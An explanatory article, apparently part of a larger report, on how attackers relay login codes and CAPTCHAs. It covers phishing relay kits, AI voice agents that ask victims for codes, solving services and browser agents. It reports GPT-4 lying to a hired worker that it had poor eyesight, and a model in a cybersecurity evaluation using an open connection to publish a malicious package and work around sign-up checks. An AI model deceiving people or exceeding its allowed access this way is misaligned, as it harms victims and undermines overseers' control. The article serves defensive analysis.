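It would be easy to think so from Proofpoint's figures for 2025. Of the accounts that attackers took over, 59% had MFA enabled. But this number means little without knowing how many accounts had MFA in the first place. If m is the share of all accounts with MFA, the risk to an account with MFA compared with one without is

relative risk = (0.59 / 0.41) ÷ (m / (1 − m))

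If 59% of all accounts had MFA, the relative risk would be 1, and MFA would have made no difference. If 70% had it, an account with MFA would have been about 38% less likely to be compromised, and if 90% had it, about 84% less likely. Proofpoint's announcement doesn't include the share of all accounts that had MFA. Even with that figure, the comparison would be rough, because organisations that require MFA may attract more determined attackers.

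Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) claims that MFA can block more than 99% of identity-based attacks. That percentage depends on the mix of attacks, so it can be true even though this kit gets past nearly every common form of MFA. If 99 of every 100 attacks were bots trying leaked or guessed passwords and the other was a live relay, a texted code that stopped every bot and no relays would still block 99%. The figure is a good reason to turn MFA on, but it doesn't measure how safe Nora is once she has followed a link to a relay.

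MFA also makes attacks harder in a way that these percentages don't measure. Without it, a criminal who buys Nora's password can use it whenever he likes, even months after it leaked. If her account also requires a texted code, he has to get her to a fake page and keep her there until she types the code. Removing MFA because of Tycoon would let criminals log in with leaked passwords alone. Phishing-resistant methods prevent that and also protect against the relay, which is why Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* lists them among the best safeguards available.

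### How much of this needed AI

Tycoon didn't need a language model to relay codes on this scale. It used a proxy, software that passes data between two connections, and criminals were selling such proxies long before 2023. *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques and Mitigating the Associated Security Risks* (2015) mentions a "Universal Man-in-the-Middle Phishing kit" that the security company RSA found on sale in 2007 for about $1,000. Malwarebytes' *Intercepting 2FA* (2022) reports that kits with features for defeating two-factor logins existed by 2017.

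Recent kits haven't changed much in this respect. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found that most of the kits it identified used straightforward techniques already known to researchers. It also reports 425 texted login codes in data leaked by such kits.

The emails did not depend on AI either. Microsoft found that Tycoon's lures came from ready-made templates, such as voicemail notices and messages about shared documents. Ordinary scripts can add personal details to a template. In a fraud on 1 June 2026 that involved no login page, one sender used a script to insert executives' names into set messages and reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Microsoft judged that nobody could have done this by hand.

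AI could still improve the lures. A language model can write a separate email to each recipient, in fluent English or Portuguese, and refer to their actual work. Microsoft says AI has changed the speed, scale and personalisation of phishing and impersonation, which it regards as techniques that already worked. That is plausible, but it is a general judgement and doesn't show how many more people typed a code into a fake page because AI wrote the email. CrowdStrike found that Tycoon's operators typically used generative AI to make convincing decoy pages for visitors who weren't their targets. Victims never saw those pages, and the relay would have worked the same way without them.

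The clearest 2026 example of AI in kit building is Kitana, a relay platform that the security company NCC Group discovered by accident, according to IT Brew's *How researchers accidentally found a large-scale threat platform*. *NCC Group flags AI fraud platform Kitana in attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes fake versions of hospitality sites in the US and Canada and of online shops in Chile and Saudi Arabia. These sites collected payment details, passwords and one-time codes while the attackers watched and could step in. According to *Kitana Shows How AI Is Reshaping Adversary-in-the-Middle Fraud* (Underhill, 2026), AI was used to develop the platform. Kitana is good evidence that criminals use AI to build relay kits, but weaker evidence that the help mattered, because older kits did the same job without it and one platform isn't enough to tell how much longer the work would have taken by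 hand.

Making kits cheaper to build would also change little for most of the people who commit these frauds. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) compares AI with the subscription market around Tycoon, since both give unskilled criminals the abilities of skilled ones. The subscriptions had already done this for login relays, letting thousands of criminals use Tycoon without building anything. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) notes that cybercriminals keep making gains even though they generally can't afford the most advanced AI.

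AI would most benefit the few people who write the kits. If it saves them a lot of time, replacements should appear sooner after each takedown. The record after March 2026 is mixed so far. Nearly four months later, Microsoft still saw no successor of Tycoon's size, but the services that surfaced from August onwards were already stealing thousands of sessions.

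## ATHR: AI voice agents that ask for the code by phone

Some criminals get the code by talking to the victim on the phone (voice phishing, or vishing), with or without a fake login page. This used to require a person who could talk convincingly to strangers for hours, but several criminal services now offer an AI voice agent instead. One of these services, ATHR, is the closest public case to an AI system relaying a login code. The email security company Abnormal AI described it on 16 April 2026.

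According to Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), ATHR's sellers charge $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. An attack starts with an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The email contains a phone number but no link, so email filters have little to detect. A recipient who calls the number reaches either a human operator or an AI agent, which describes suspicious activity on the account and eventually asks the caller to read out a six-digit verification code. Presumably the real company sends this code when somebody tries to get into the account.

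### What the screenshots show

Abnormal AI's evidence is mainly screenshots of ATHR's control panel. They show the AI agent's script, the panel that tracks people on the fake login pages, and a log of email addresses and passwords that someone had entered seconds apart. The live dashboard showed 243 interactions, 12 active sessions and 87% "campaign utilization".

These dashboard numbers don't measure a success rate or show how many codes, if any, the AI agent obtained. Abnormal AI doesn't define an interaction, which could be anything from an opened page to a completed call. Elsewhere in the panel, a session is a target's browser on a fake page, so the 12 active sessions may not be phone calls. Human operators can also take calls, so some of the activity may not involve the AI agent.

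From what the software can do, Abnormal AI infers that one operator can now run campaigns against several brands at once without hiring trained callers, and it expects such attacks to become more frequent as a result. Both claims are plausible, but the company sells protection against this kind of email and recommends it in the same article, so the screenshots are better evidence than the forecast.

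### Who enters the code at the real site

To complete a relay, someone has to enter the code at the real site before it expires. Abnormal AI shows ATHR collecting information for an operator but doesn't show the AI agent logging in anywhere, so a person probably logs in.

Six days later, SOCRadar's *How AI Changed Vishing* (2026) described PlugValley, a similar service in which the division of labour is clearer. SOCRadar also sells security defences. A synthetic voice talks to the victim while a human operator watches a dashboard and clicks a button for each piece of information the voice should ask for. When the victim reads out a code, it appears on the operator's screen with a button for copying it.

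SOCRadar published the log of one successful call. The operator clicked the button to request a code 27 seconds after the victim answered. The victim pressed a key one second later, and the code appeared 22 seconds after that. The call lasted 56 seconds. In another session, the victim hung up after the operator triggered the request.

Twenty-two seconds is fast enough even for an app code, which usually stays valid for at least 30 seconds after the user reads it. Even if the victim looked at the app as soon as the voice asked, and at the worst possible moment, the operator still had about 8 seconds to paste the code. A texted code would normally leave far more time. A human operator can therefore finish the relay in time, so the AI only has to handle the conversation.

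Unlike ATHR, AnonyMousKIT uses ordinary web software to collect the one-time code, and its AI agent asks aloud for a secret that doesn't expire. The service is for people who have stolen iPhones and can't resell them because Apple's Activation Lock ties each phone to its owner's account. SOCRadar's *Exposing AnonyMousKIT* explains that the AI agent poses as Apple support and asks for the phone's passcode, the four or six digits that unlock the screen. The agent then directs the owner to a fake web page, which collects the Apple password and the one-time code. Everything goes to the service's operators.

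SOCRadar recovered records of 200 AnonyMousKIT calls made between August 2025 and May 2026, nearly all of them to Brazil:

| How the call ended | Calls |
|---|---|
| Victim hung up | 100 |
| Silence until the system gave up | 48 |
| No answer | 24 |
| Busy line or technical error | 28 |

This is the best public record of criminals using AI voice agents on real people, but it doesn't contain a success rate either. A hang-up doesn't show whether the person had already given away the passcode. SOCRadar published part of one conversation in which the owner did give it, though the software misheard the digits at first. Most calls probably didn't get that far. The median call lasted 22 seconds, while the owner's two long pauses in the published conversation lasted 34 seconds in total.

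In a newer kit, Balonx, a language model conducts the whole conversation as a fictional bank employee. KnowBe4, which sells security training, reports this in *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026), based on research by Group-IB. The conversation is only part of a relay, because someone or something still has to use the code.

### The human callers that AI would replace

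Human callers already have good software for this. In *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), Okta, which sells login systems to companies, examined several phishing kits built for them. The caller pretends to be from the victim's IT department and sends her to a fake login page. When she enters her password, the caller types it into the real site, sees which proof of identity the site requires, and changes the fake page to match.

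This works even with number-matching prompts, because the caller can tell the victim which number to enter. Unlike a web relay such as Tycoon 2FA, a caller can also explain why the victim should expect the request. Okta says passkeys and its own phishing-resistant product protect against these calls. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but NIST's guidelines support the advice.

Okta later got an inside view of a larger operation. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes Work Panel, software that gives hired callers and their managers separate screens. The caller finds a target and keeps her talking while the manager watches her browser, chooses which fake page she sees next, and receives her password and codes. The caller never sees the password or codes, so can't steal them from the gang.

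So the gang had already separated talking to the victim from handling her code. The AI agents in the criminal services take over some or all of the talking. No published evidence shows these agents also entering the code at the real site.

In laboratory tests described in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o model to a voice interface and a web browser. A researcher played a victim who believed whatever the agent said. In the bank test, the agent asked for the username, password and login code, entered them at Bank of America's real site, and transferred money. The researchers checked that the transfer had gone through.

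The agent attempted five scams five times each and succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). It got into a Gmail account three times out of five but completed the bank transfer only once, in 183 seconds. Many failures happened because it misheard a username or password, and the bank's complicated website caused others.

The test shows that an AI system can complete this kind of relay if the victim cooperates. The percentages are very rough because they are based on five attempts per scam, and they are out of date because GPT-4o is now an old model. Fang and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on what later agents would manage. The experiment leaves out the hardest part for a criminal, persuading a stranger to read out the code.

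### How many people give in

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion with live phone calls in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up information about it. Each participant received three calls from an AI system. In two calls it made harmless requests, and in the third it tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

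Participants didn't know that the callers were automated. The researchers divided them into four groups of 60, and each group heard more about the danger than the one before:

| Instructions before the calls | Gave away the information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| Also, examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 | 38% |
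| Also, criminals have attacked this company by phone before | 20 of 60 | 33% |

(The middle two counts come from subtracting the failed calls that Figueiredo and colleagues list for each group.) Overall, 124 people (52%) gave the information away. The phone number was the easiest to get (61%) and the password the hardest (44%).

The warnings clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from telling people what to protect. Adding the story about earlier attacks stopped only three more people out of 60, which could easily be chance. Of the people who disclosed nothing, 48 avoided a direct refusal by saying they weren't authorised or by passing the caller to a colleague or an email address. This is useful for training, because many people seem to find it easier to refer a caller elsewhere than to say no.

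These percentages can't be applied to real customers. The participants were paid to play a helpful secretary and had nothing of their own to lose by giving away a fictional password. But a real criminal may know more about the victim and can frighten her about her own money. The experiment also didn't involve one-time codes or include human callers for comparison. Both the original version of the paper and the published one, *Sounds Vishy* (2025), acknowledge that the results don't directly extend to the real world.

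Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human voices in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They had 4,100 US adults each hear or read one scam call and say whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The figure was highest, at 36%, for a call from someone posing as a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and sometimes slightly higher.

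The scenarios most like ATHR's, fake calls about a MasterCard or Gmail account, were much less effective. The odds of complying were more than five times higher when the caller used a sister's cloned voice than when the caller claimed to be from MasterCard. This is mildly encouraging for banks, but listening to a recording is very different from talking to someone who answers back, and the 16.5% includes people who were unsure.

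Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, and that their evidence doesn't point to superhuman persuasion, though later systems might have it. Their results fit that conclusion fairly well. An AI that only matches an ordinary caller is still useful to a criminal if each call costs very little.

### Does it help to recognise an AI voice?

People aren't good at telling AI voices from human ones, so advising customers to hang up on anyone who sounds artificial would offer limited protection. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, listeners correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time but recognised human callers as human less than half the time. They seem to have been suspicious of callers in general.

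In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found even worse performance. Their 22 participants heard 16 scam clips, half spoken by people and half by software, and identified only 37.5% correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. Participants were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The sample was tiny and the clips lasted only ten to fifteen seconds, so the exact percentage means little.

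Recognising the AI may not protect people. After the calls in their experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues told participants that the callers had been automated and asked when they had suspected it. About 82% said they had noticed immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of this may be hindsight, but some people must have suspected a machine and still given it the information. Legitimate companies use automated callers too, so an artificial voice doesn't prove that a call is a scam.

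### What automation changes

An AI caller changes how much each request for a code costs and how many people a gang can ask at once, but it doesn't make the code easier to guess.

The published costs cover different things:

| Source | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SOCRadar's AnonyMousKIT records, 2025–26 | $0.096 | One attempted call, answered or not |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | $0.39 | One call seeking confidential information |
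| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | $0.50–1.16 | One successful call in the role-play |
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | $0.12–2.51 | One successful scam on a fully cooperative victim |

The price of a code also depends on how often people give in:

cost per code = cost per call ÷ share of calls that produce a code

At AnonyMousKIT's 9.6 cents per call, each code would cost about $10 if 1% of calls succeeded. If AI calls succeeded only as often as Tycoon's emails, which had roughly one known victim per 5,000 messages, each code would cost about $480. Nobody has published the real success rate for criminal AI calls. But a code for a valuable account may be worth thousands of dollars, so even a very low success rate could be profitable.

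Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose a scammer $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems they tested would make between $1 and $3 an hour. At those rates, a buyer running a single line day and night would take two to six months to earn back ATHR's $4,000 price, before paying the sellers their 10%. The sellers presumably expect their customers to run several lines or find richer victims than average.

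Gangs don't necessarily pay callers US wages, or pay them anything for failed calls. Diallo found that Work Panel's operators pay callers for each successful capture, so a failed call costs them almost nothing in labour, while an AI call costs money every time. Automation may therefore save less than the hourly comparison suggests. Not having to recruit fluent speakers could matter more. SOCRadar makes a similar point about PlugValley, which lets someone with poor English and no experience of persuading people run calls in English.

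One AI voice agent can also hold thousands of conversations at once, according to Bennett (2026) in *When 'Apple Support' Calls, the Voice on the Line Might Be AI*. Bennett's company, Adaptive Security, sells training against such calls, and the article gives no measurement to support the figure. Still, it's a reasonable guess about what the technology allows, because a provider can run many copies of the same software.

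The criminal cases don't show anything on that scale. AnonyMousKIT's 200 calls over nine months come to less than one a day, and its operators seem to have used the voice agent as an occasional extra. They tried to send 691 phishing emails in under five months of 2026, and the emails continued for two months after the last recorded AI call.

PlugValley is limited instead by its operator, who has to follow the call and click for each item. One person could perhaps manage a few such calls at a time, but surely not thousands, so the example doesn't support SOCRadar's conclusion that AI has removed the human bottleneck from vishing. Even where an AI agent handles the whole conversation, the gang still needs someone to use each code before it expires, unless software does that too. The experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that the need for a person at this step won't last, though it isn't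 evidence that any criminal has removed it.

### Warnings while the call is in progress

Phone networks are unusually well placed to detect these scams because they carry both the call and the texted code. According to TelecomTalk's *Bharti Airtel introduces AI alert to curb OTP-led banking fraud during calls*, the large Indian mobile operator Bharti Airtel has a system that looks for bank codes that arrive while a customer is on an incoming call resembling known scams. ("OTP" is short for one-time password, another name for a one-time code.) The system then immediately warns the customer not to share the code.

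If Nora has to look at her screen to read the code, she may see a warning that appears at the same moment. In SOCRadar's log, the victim gave the code in 22 seconds, so a warning that took a minute to arrive would have been too late. Nora also doesn't need to install an app or remember her training, because the network does the checking.

Airtel started the service in the state of Haryana and said it would extend it to all its customers in India within two weeks. The company says extensive trials showed high accuracy, but the announcement gives no figures for how many scams the system caught, how often it raised a false alarm, or how many customers withheld their codes because of a warning.

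False alarms could be a problem because people often receive bank codes during innocent calls, for example when they pay for something over the phone. As an invented example, if one in every 1,000 calls during which a bank code arrives is a scam, and the system correctly identifies 99% of scams and 99% of innocent calls, then in 100,000 such calls it would catch 99 of the 100 scams and give 999 false warnings, so only about one warning in eleven would be right.

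A single false warning does little harm because the customer can ignore it, but she may get used to ignoring warnings. Airtel could reduce that risk by recognising scam calls from other signs, such as the behaviour of the calling number, and it says its system combines several signals. Without published results, it's hard to know whether that is enough.

The system also wouldn't notice a code that an app generates on the phone, because it responds to codes that banks send over Airtel's network. The announcement refers to incoming calls, whereas ATHR's victims call the number themselves. The warning would probably help most against the fraud Airtel designed it for, in which someone calls pretending to be a bank or a delivery company and asks for a texted code.

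Some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are trying what Okta calls a live caller check. The customer opens the company's app during the call to see whether she is speaking to one of its representatives. The company knows which customers its staff are talking to, so it doesn't have to judge which calls look suspicious, and the check works however human the caller sounds. Okta gives no results for these trials, and a customer who already trusts the caller may not think to check.

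## CAPTCHAs: from paid human solvers to AI agents

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as copying distorted letters or finding the buses in a grid of photos, that a website uses to keep automated programs out. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Sites put CAPTCHAs in front of anything a program could abuse in bulk, such as sign-up forms, comment boxes and login pages.

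A CAPTCHA is meant to show only that a human is present, unlike the code that Nora's bank texts her, which is meant to show that Nora is logging in. Anyone's answer to a CAPTCHA will do, so a program can send it to a person anywhere in the world and submit that person's answer.

The person who solves a CAPTCHA may not know what the answer is for. In 2007 the security company Trend Micro found a program in which a woman undressed a little further each time the user typed the letters from a picture. The pictures were CAPTCHAs from Yahoo's sign-up page. More often the person knows and gets paid. This resembles the terrorist fraud that Bengio and colleagues described, in which the cardholder willingly helps the impostor.

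When someone passes a CAPTCHA, the provider issues a token that works once, for a short time, on one site. But the token doesn't show who solved the puzzle or for whom. At a sign-up form, the site couldn't check that anyway, because it doesn't know the visitor yet.

### A market for answers

By 2010, solving CAPTCHAs for money was an established business. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought answers from several services and signed up as workers. A thousand answers cost as little as $1, and some workers earned about $0.50 per thousand. The researchers argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged as a cost to abusers, which keeps out those who earn less from abuse than the price of an answer and hardly affects the others.

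Software has since taken over much of the work. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found AI solvers now rival human workers at the major services. It also cites an estimate that the market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a range so wide that the market's size remains largely unknown.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known case of an AI system relaying a CAPTCHA comes from a safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing group later became METR, was checking whether GPT-4 could gain resources and act on its own. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, asking for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it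 should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

News reports often made the model sound more independent than it was. GPT-4 couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the centre's notes, noted that a researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The test is decent evidence that the model could produce a useful lie when questioned, but it doesn't show that the model could have set up the relay alone.

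The lie was also needed only because the model was dealing with a curious stranger. It had told the worker that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. Such services routinely sell answers to software, so customers don't have to explain why they want them.

### What the services can do now

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University measured how well seven commercial solving services and eight browser agents could get past current defences. They built seven web pages with login forms and protected them with four widely used products, some in more than one version. The pages were online for over eight months before the final tests so that the products had some ordinary traffic to learn from.

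hCaptcha sets puzzles, and the researchers used an easy and a hard version. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows a checkbox or nothing, then a grid of images if the visit seems suspicious. Its successor, reCAPTCHA v3, never shows a puzzle. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides what to do with the score. The default pass mark is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works mostly in the background, by checking the visitor's browser.

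Each service made 100 attempts at every CAPTCHA type it offered. The researchers sent each token to the product's checking system rather than relying on the service's own report of success. For v3, an attempt counted as a success only if the score was above 0.5.

| Defence | Services offering it | Success rate per service | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 54.7 s |
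| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58–100% | 92.6 s |
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49.4 s |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% | 52.7 s |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63% | 17.5 s |
| Turnstile, visible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 13.8 s |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 17.0 s |

All seven services succeeded in all 100 trials on each version of reCAPTCHA v2. Their prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand answers, so even the most expensive answers cost half a cent each. The lowest price has fallen from about $1 to $0.10 per thousand in 16 years.

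It isn't clear how many of these attempts were relays. Some services returned v2 answers in 4 to 11 seconds, which Ousat and colleagues take as a sign of software. Others took between 40 seconds and about two minutes, which fits a human worker or a real browser behind the service. In both cases, the customer gets the same kind of token and the site accepts it.

hCaptcha held up better mainly because few services sold answers to it. Only two of the seven did, and one of those managed just 58% on the hard puzzles. That is some protection against criminals who use whatever their usual supplier offers, though it could disappear if more suppliers found the work worthwhile.

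The services did worst on reCAPTCHA v3. Three never reached the pass mark, and the other four succeeded 26%, 30%, 41% and 63% of the time, for an average of 23% across all seven. Ousat and colleagues think this is because v3 scores the visit itself, including the browser and its history, and an answer produced on a service's own machines carries little of that information. Unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA, v3 partly ties the answer to the session it came from.

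For an attacker, though, a low success rate matters only through the price:

cost per accepted answer = price per answer ÷ success rate

The most successful service charged $1.80 to $3 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At a 63% success rate, an accepted v3 answer would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 cents, even if the service charged for its failures. This is still very cheap if the account behind the CAPTCHA is worth a dollar. The calculation doesn't include blocking visitors who fail repeatedly, which a site could do to make failures more expensive.

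The four products are widely used. The researchers found at least one of them on the home pages of 35,786 of about 350,000 popular sites. Of these, 67% used v3 and 25% used v2. The true number is certainly higher, since most CAPTCHAs are on inner pages such as sign-up forms.

### Browser agents and borrowed trust

Unlike a solving service, a browser agent controls the browser that the verifier is judging. Ousat and colleagues found that acceptance depended more on the state of the agent's browser and account than on its skill with puzzles. An agent finished filling in the form in 55% to 99% of attempts, depending on its language model, but every login it completed passed v3. One of the eight, Perplexity's browser Comet, declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about getting around authentication.

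The scores on those completed logins were between 0.9 and 1, about what genuine users get, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't have helped. The researchers recommend tying the verdict to a device or account that an attacker can't move elsewhere. They also point out that any defence of this kind has to rely on signs of trust that are common among ordinary people, or the site will turn customers away, but an attacker can usually obtain those signs too.

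They tested only desktop Chrome on their own pages, and Google has since merged both versions of reCAPTCHA into a wider anti-fraud product. The scores could differ on another site or after an update.

### Agents that have to solve the puzzle themselves

General-purpose AI models do much worse than the solving services when they have to solve a puzzle on the page. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA, including text to copy, jigsaw pieces to slide into place and icons to click in a given order. Each model looked at the page and clicked, typed or dragged until it submitted an answer or ran out of time.

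The researchers then made the pages more realistic. They surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, made some puzzles harder, and in the strictest version checked how the model had reached its answer:

success = (answer is correct) × (actions fit the way the puzzle should be solved)

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a correct answer with implausible actions counts as a failure. To pass a slider puzzle, for example, a model would have to drag the piece along in a believable way as well as leave it in the right place. The five strongest models scored as follows:

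| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

(The harder puzzles cover five of the ten kinds, and the action checks cover eight.)

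All five models copied distorted text correctly at least 97% of the time. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and even Opus succeeded only 55.5% of the time on clean pages. Models often identified the right target but clicked slightly off it, or lost track of what they had already done.

Opus did best on clean pages, but when the checker looked at its actions, its score on the same eight kinds of puzzle fell from 88% to 23.8%, behind both Gemini and GPT-5.4. Opus could usually find the answer, so it failed because of how it moved pieces or clicked. Real CAPTCHA products also check behaviour, but Song and colleagues didn't try to copy any product's full system, so the last column isn't an estimate of how these models would do on a live site.

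Some of the numbers also look noisy. GPT-5.4 aligned sliders correctly 68.5% of the time on clean pages and 100% of the time on cluttered ones. Qwen-Max improved slightly when the action checks were added, although such checks can only reject answers. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the drop in the last column is too large and too consistent among the leading models for noise to explain.

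A program that fails a CAPTCHA can often try again. If a site allowed five attempts and each were independent, a model with a 45% success rate would get through about 95% of the time, and one with a 23.8% rate about 74% of the time. The true figures would be lower, because a model that fails at one kind of puzzle may keep failing at it. Sites can't respond by allowing only one attempt, because people fail too. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) that human accuracy ranged from about 50% to 85%, depending on the type of CAPTCHA.

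The scores will also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since followed Claude Opus 4.6 with versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Researchers are also training agents specifically for these tasks, and *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a large dataset made for that purpose. Precise clicking and dragging seem like skills that more training could improve, so it would be unwise for a site's defences to depend on today's models being bad at them.

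### Claude Mythos 5 tries to open an account

During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 encountered a CAPTCHA and had nobody to pass it to. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and published a detailed analysis and the transcript in September.

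The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and registering an email address required a phone number. It tried to buy a number with payment credentials, then looked for cryptocurrency to pay with, but failed. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and used it to register an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it.

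The accounts of the model's trouble with CAPTCHAs come mostly from Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read through the transcript. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) puts the transcript at 1,022 pages. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and kept going back over the same images without settling on one. It took so long that the challenge expired and it had to start again. It later found that it had created an email address half an hour earlier and hadn't needed to keep solving CAPTCHAs.

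Anthropic's analysis describes the same part of the session as attempts to register email accounts and find a phone number, so the detail about the expired challenge comes from Dellinger's account of the transcript, not the company's summary. The detail is plausible because CAPTCHAs expire and the model was clearly slow.

Fraser's remark that CAPTCHAs took up "like 95% of the transcript" is harder to accept literally. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model took 1,881 actions. It began trying email providers at about action 85 and began publishing its package at about action 1,395. Even if every action in between had been spent on CAPTCHAs, they would make up only about 70% of the total, and the model spent around 260 of those actions looking for a phone number. Fraser may have meant the share of text, since the model wrote at length about each puzzle.

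This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 fails at CAPTCHAs. But it helps explain why relays are useful to software that is otherwise very capable. A solving service would have charged half a cent or less for an answer, but Mythos 5 couldn't find a way to pay for anything. In the GPT-4 test, the researchers provided the practical help that Mythos 5 lacked.

The phone requirement was probably the better of the two obstacles, because a phone number costs money and the model couldn't produce one by reasoning alone. It failed because PyPI accepted email addresses from a provider that didn't require a phone number. Any site that relies on someone else's check has this problem, since an attacker needs to find only one provider with a weaker check.

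### Checking the device instead

Instead of setting a puzzle, a site can ask for proof that a visitor's device is genuine. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 to provide this proof, with Cloudflare and Fastly as partners. When Nora's phone opens a site that supports them, Apple checks that the phone is real and her Apple account is in good standing. Another company then signs a token, and the phone gives it to the site. The signer can't see what it is signing, so it can't later link the token to Nora. The site learns only that an acceptable device asked for access.

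Privacy Pass, the standard behind these tokens, lets a site tie a token to its own name and to a specific challenge. This should make it harder to trick a stranger's phone into supplying a token for another site, much as the striptease program tricked people into solving Yahoo's CAPTCHAs. It does little against an attacker who owns the phone, because software can operate a genuine phone with nobody near it.

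So the protection depends on how many tokens each phone can collect. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and lasts a year. At 100 tokens a day, it would collect 36,500 tokens at about 0.27 cents each, which is within the range solving services charge now. At ten a day, each token would cost 2.7 cents. Apple has said it can limit how quickly a device gets tokens, partly to catch racks of phones run for this purpose. But the limit can't be so tight that it interferes with people who browse a lot.

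Ousat and colleagues recommend device checks of this general kind because they make trusted browser state harder to copy between machines. However, people with old or unusual devices may have trouble getting in, and companies like Apple and Google gain more say over who can use the web. Google dropped a related proposal for browsers, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 after critics raised these kinds of objections.

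### One credential per person

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check that Nora is a real person who doesn't already have a personhood credential from it, then put one on her phone. She could use it to prove to a website that she is a person without giving her name. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so sites couldn't track her by comparing records, but a site would see the same pseudonym each time she returned.

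This last feature is the main improvement on a CAPTCHA. A paid worker can solve thousands of puzzles for the same site, and each answer looks like it came from a new visitor. With a credential, the site can allow one account per pseudonym, and if it bans Nora, she can't come back as someone else.

Nora could, however, lend or sell her credential. The site would receive a genuine proof that didn't show she was acting for someone else. Requiring her fingerprint each time would stop a thief who had taken her phone, but a buyer could still relay requests to her for approval, just as CAPTCHAs are relayed to human solvers.

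Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may transfer credentials, but their case rests more on limiting the scale of deception than on stopping all of it. Opening 10,000 accounts behind a CAPTCHA takes 10,000 answers, which cost at most $50 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found. If each person can have only one account, the buyer has to find 10,000 people, and paying each of them $5 (an invented price) would cost $50,000.

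The price might fall below $5, though. Someone who doesn't plan to use a site loses very little by selling her place on it, and she could do the same for every other site she doesn't need. CAPTCHA-solving services have already found workers who would accept a twentieth of a cent per puzzle. News reports in 2023 also described people selling accounts for Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give each of them one digital identity. The sellers had completed the scan themselves before handing over their accounts.

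Having several issuers would weaken the limit further. If a site accepted credentials from five issuers and Nora qualified with all of them, she could open five accounts. But relying on a single issuer would give that issuer a great deal of power and shut out anyone it refused or couldn't check, such as people without identity documents.

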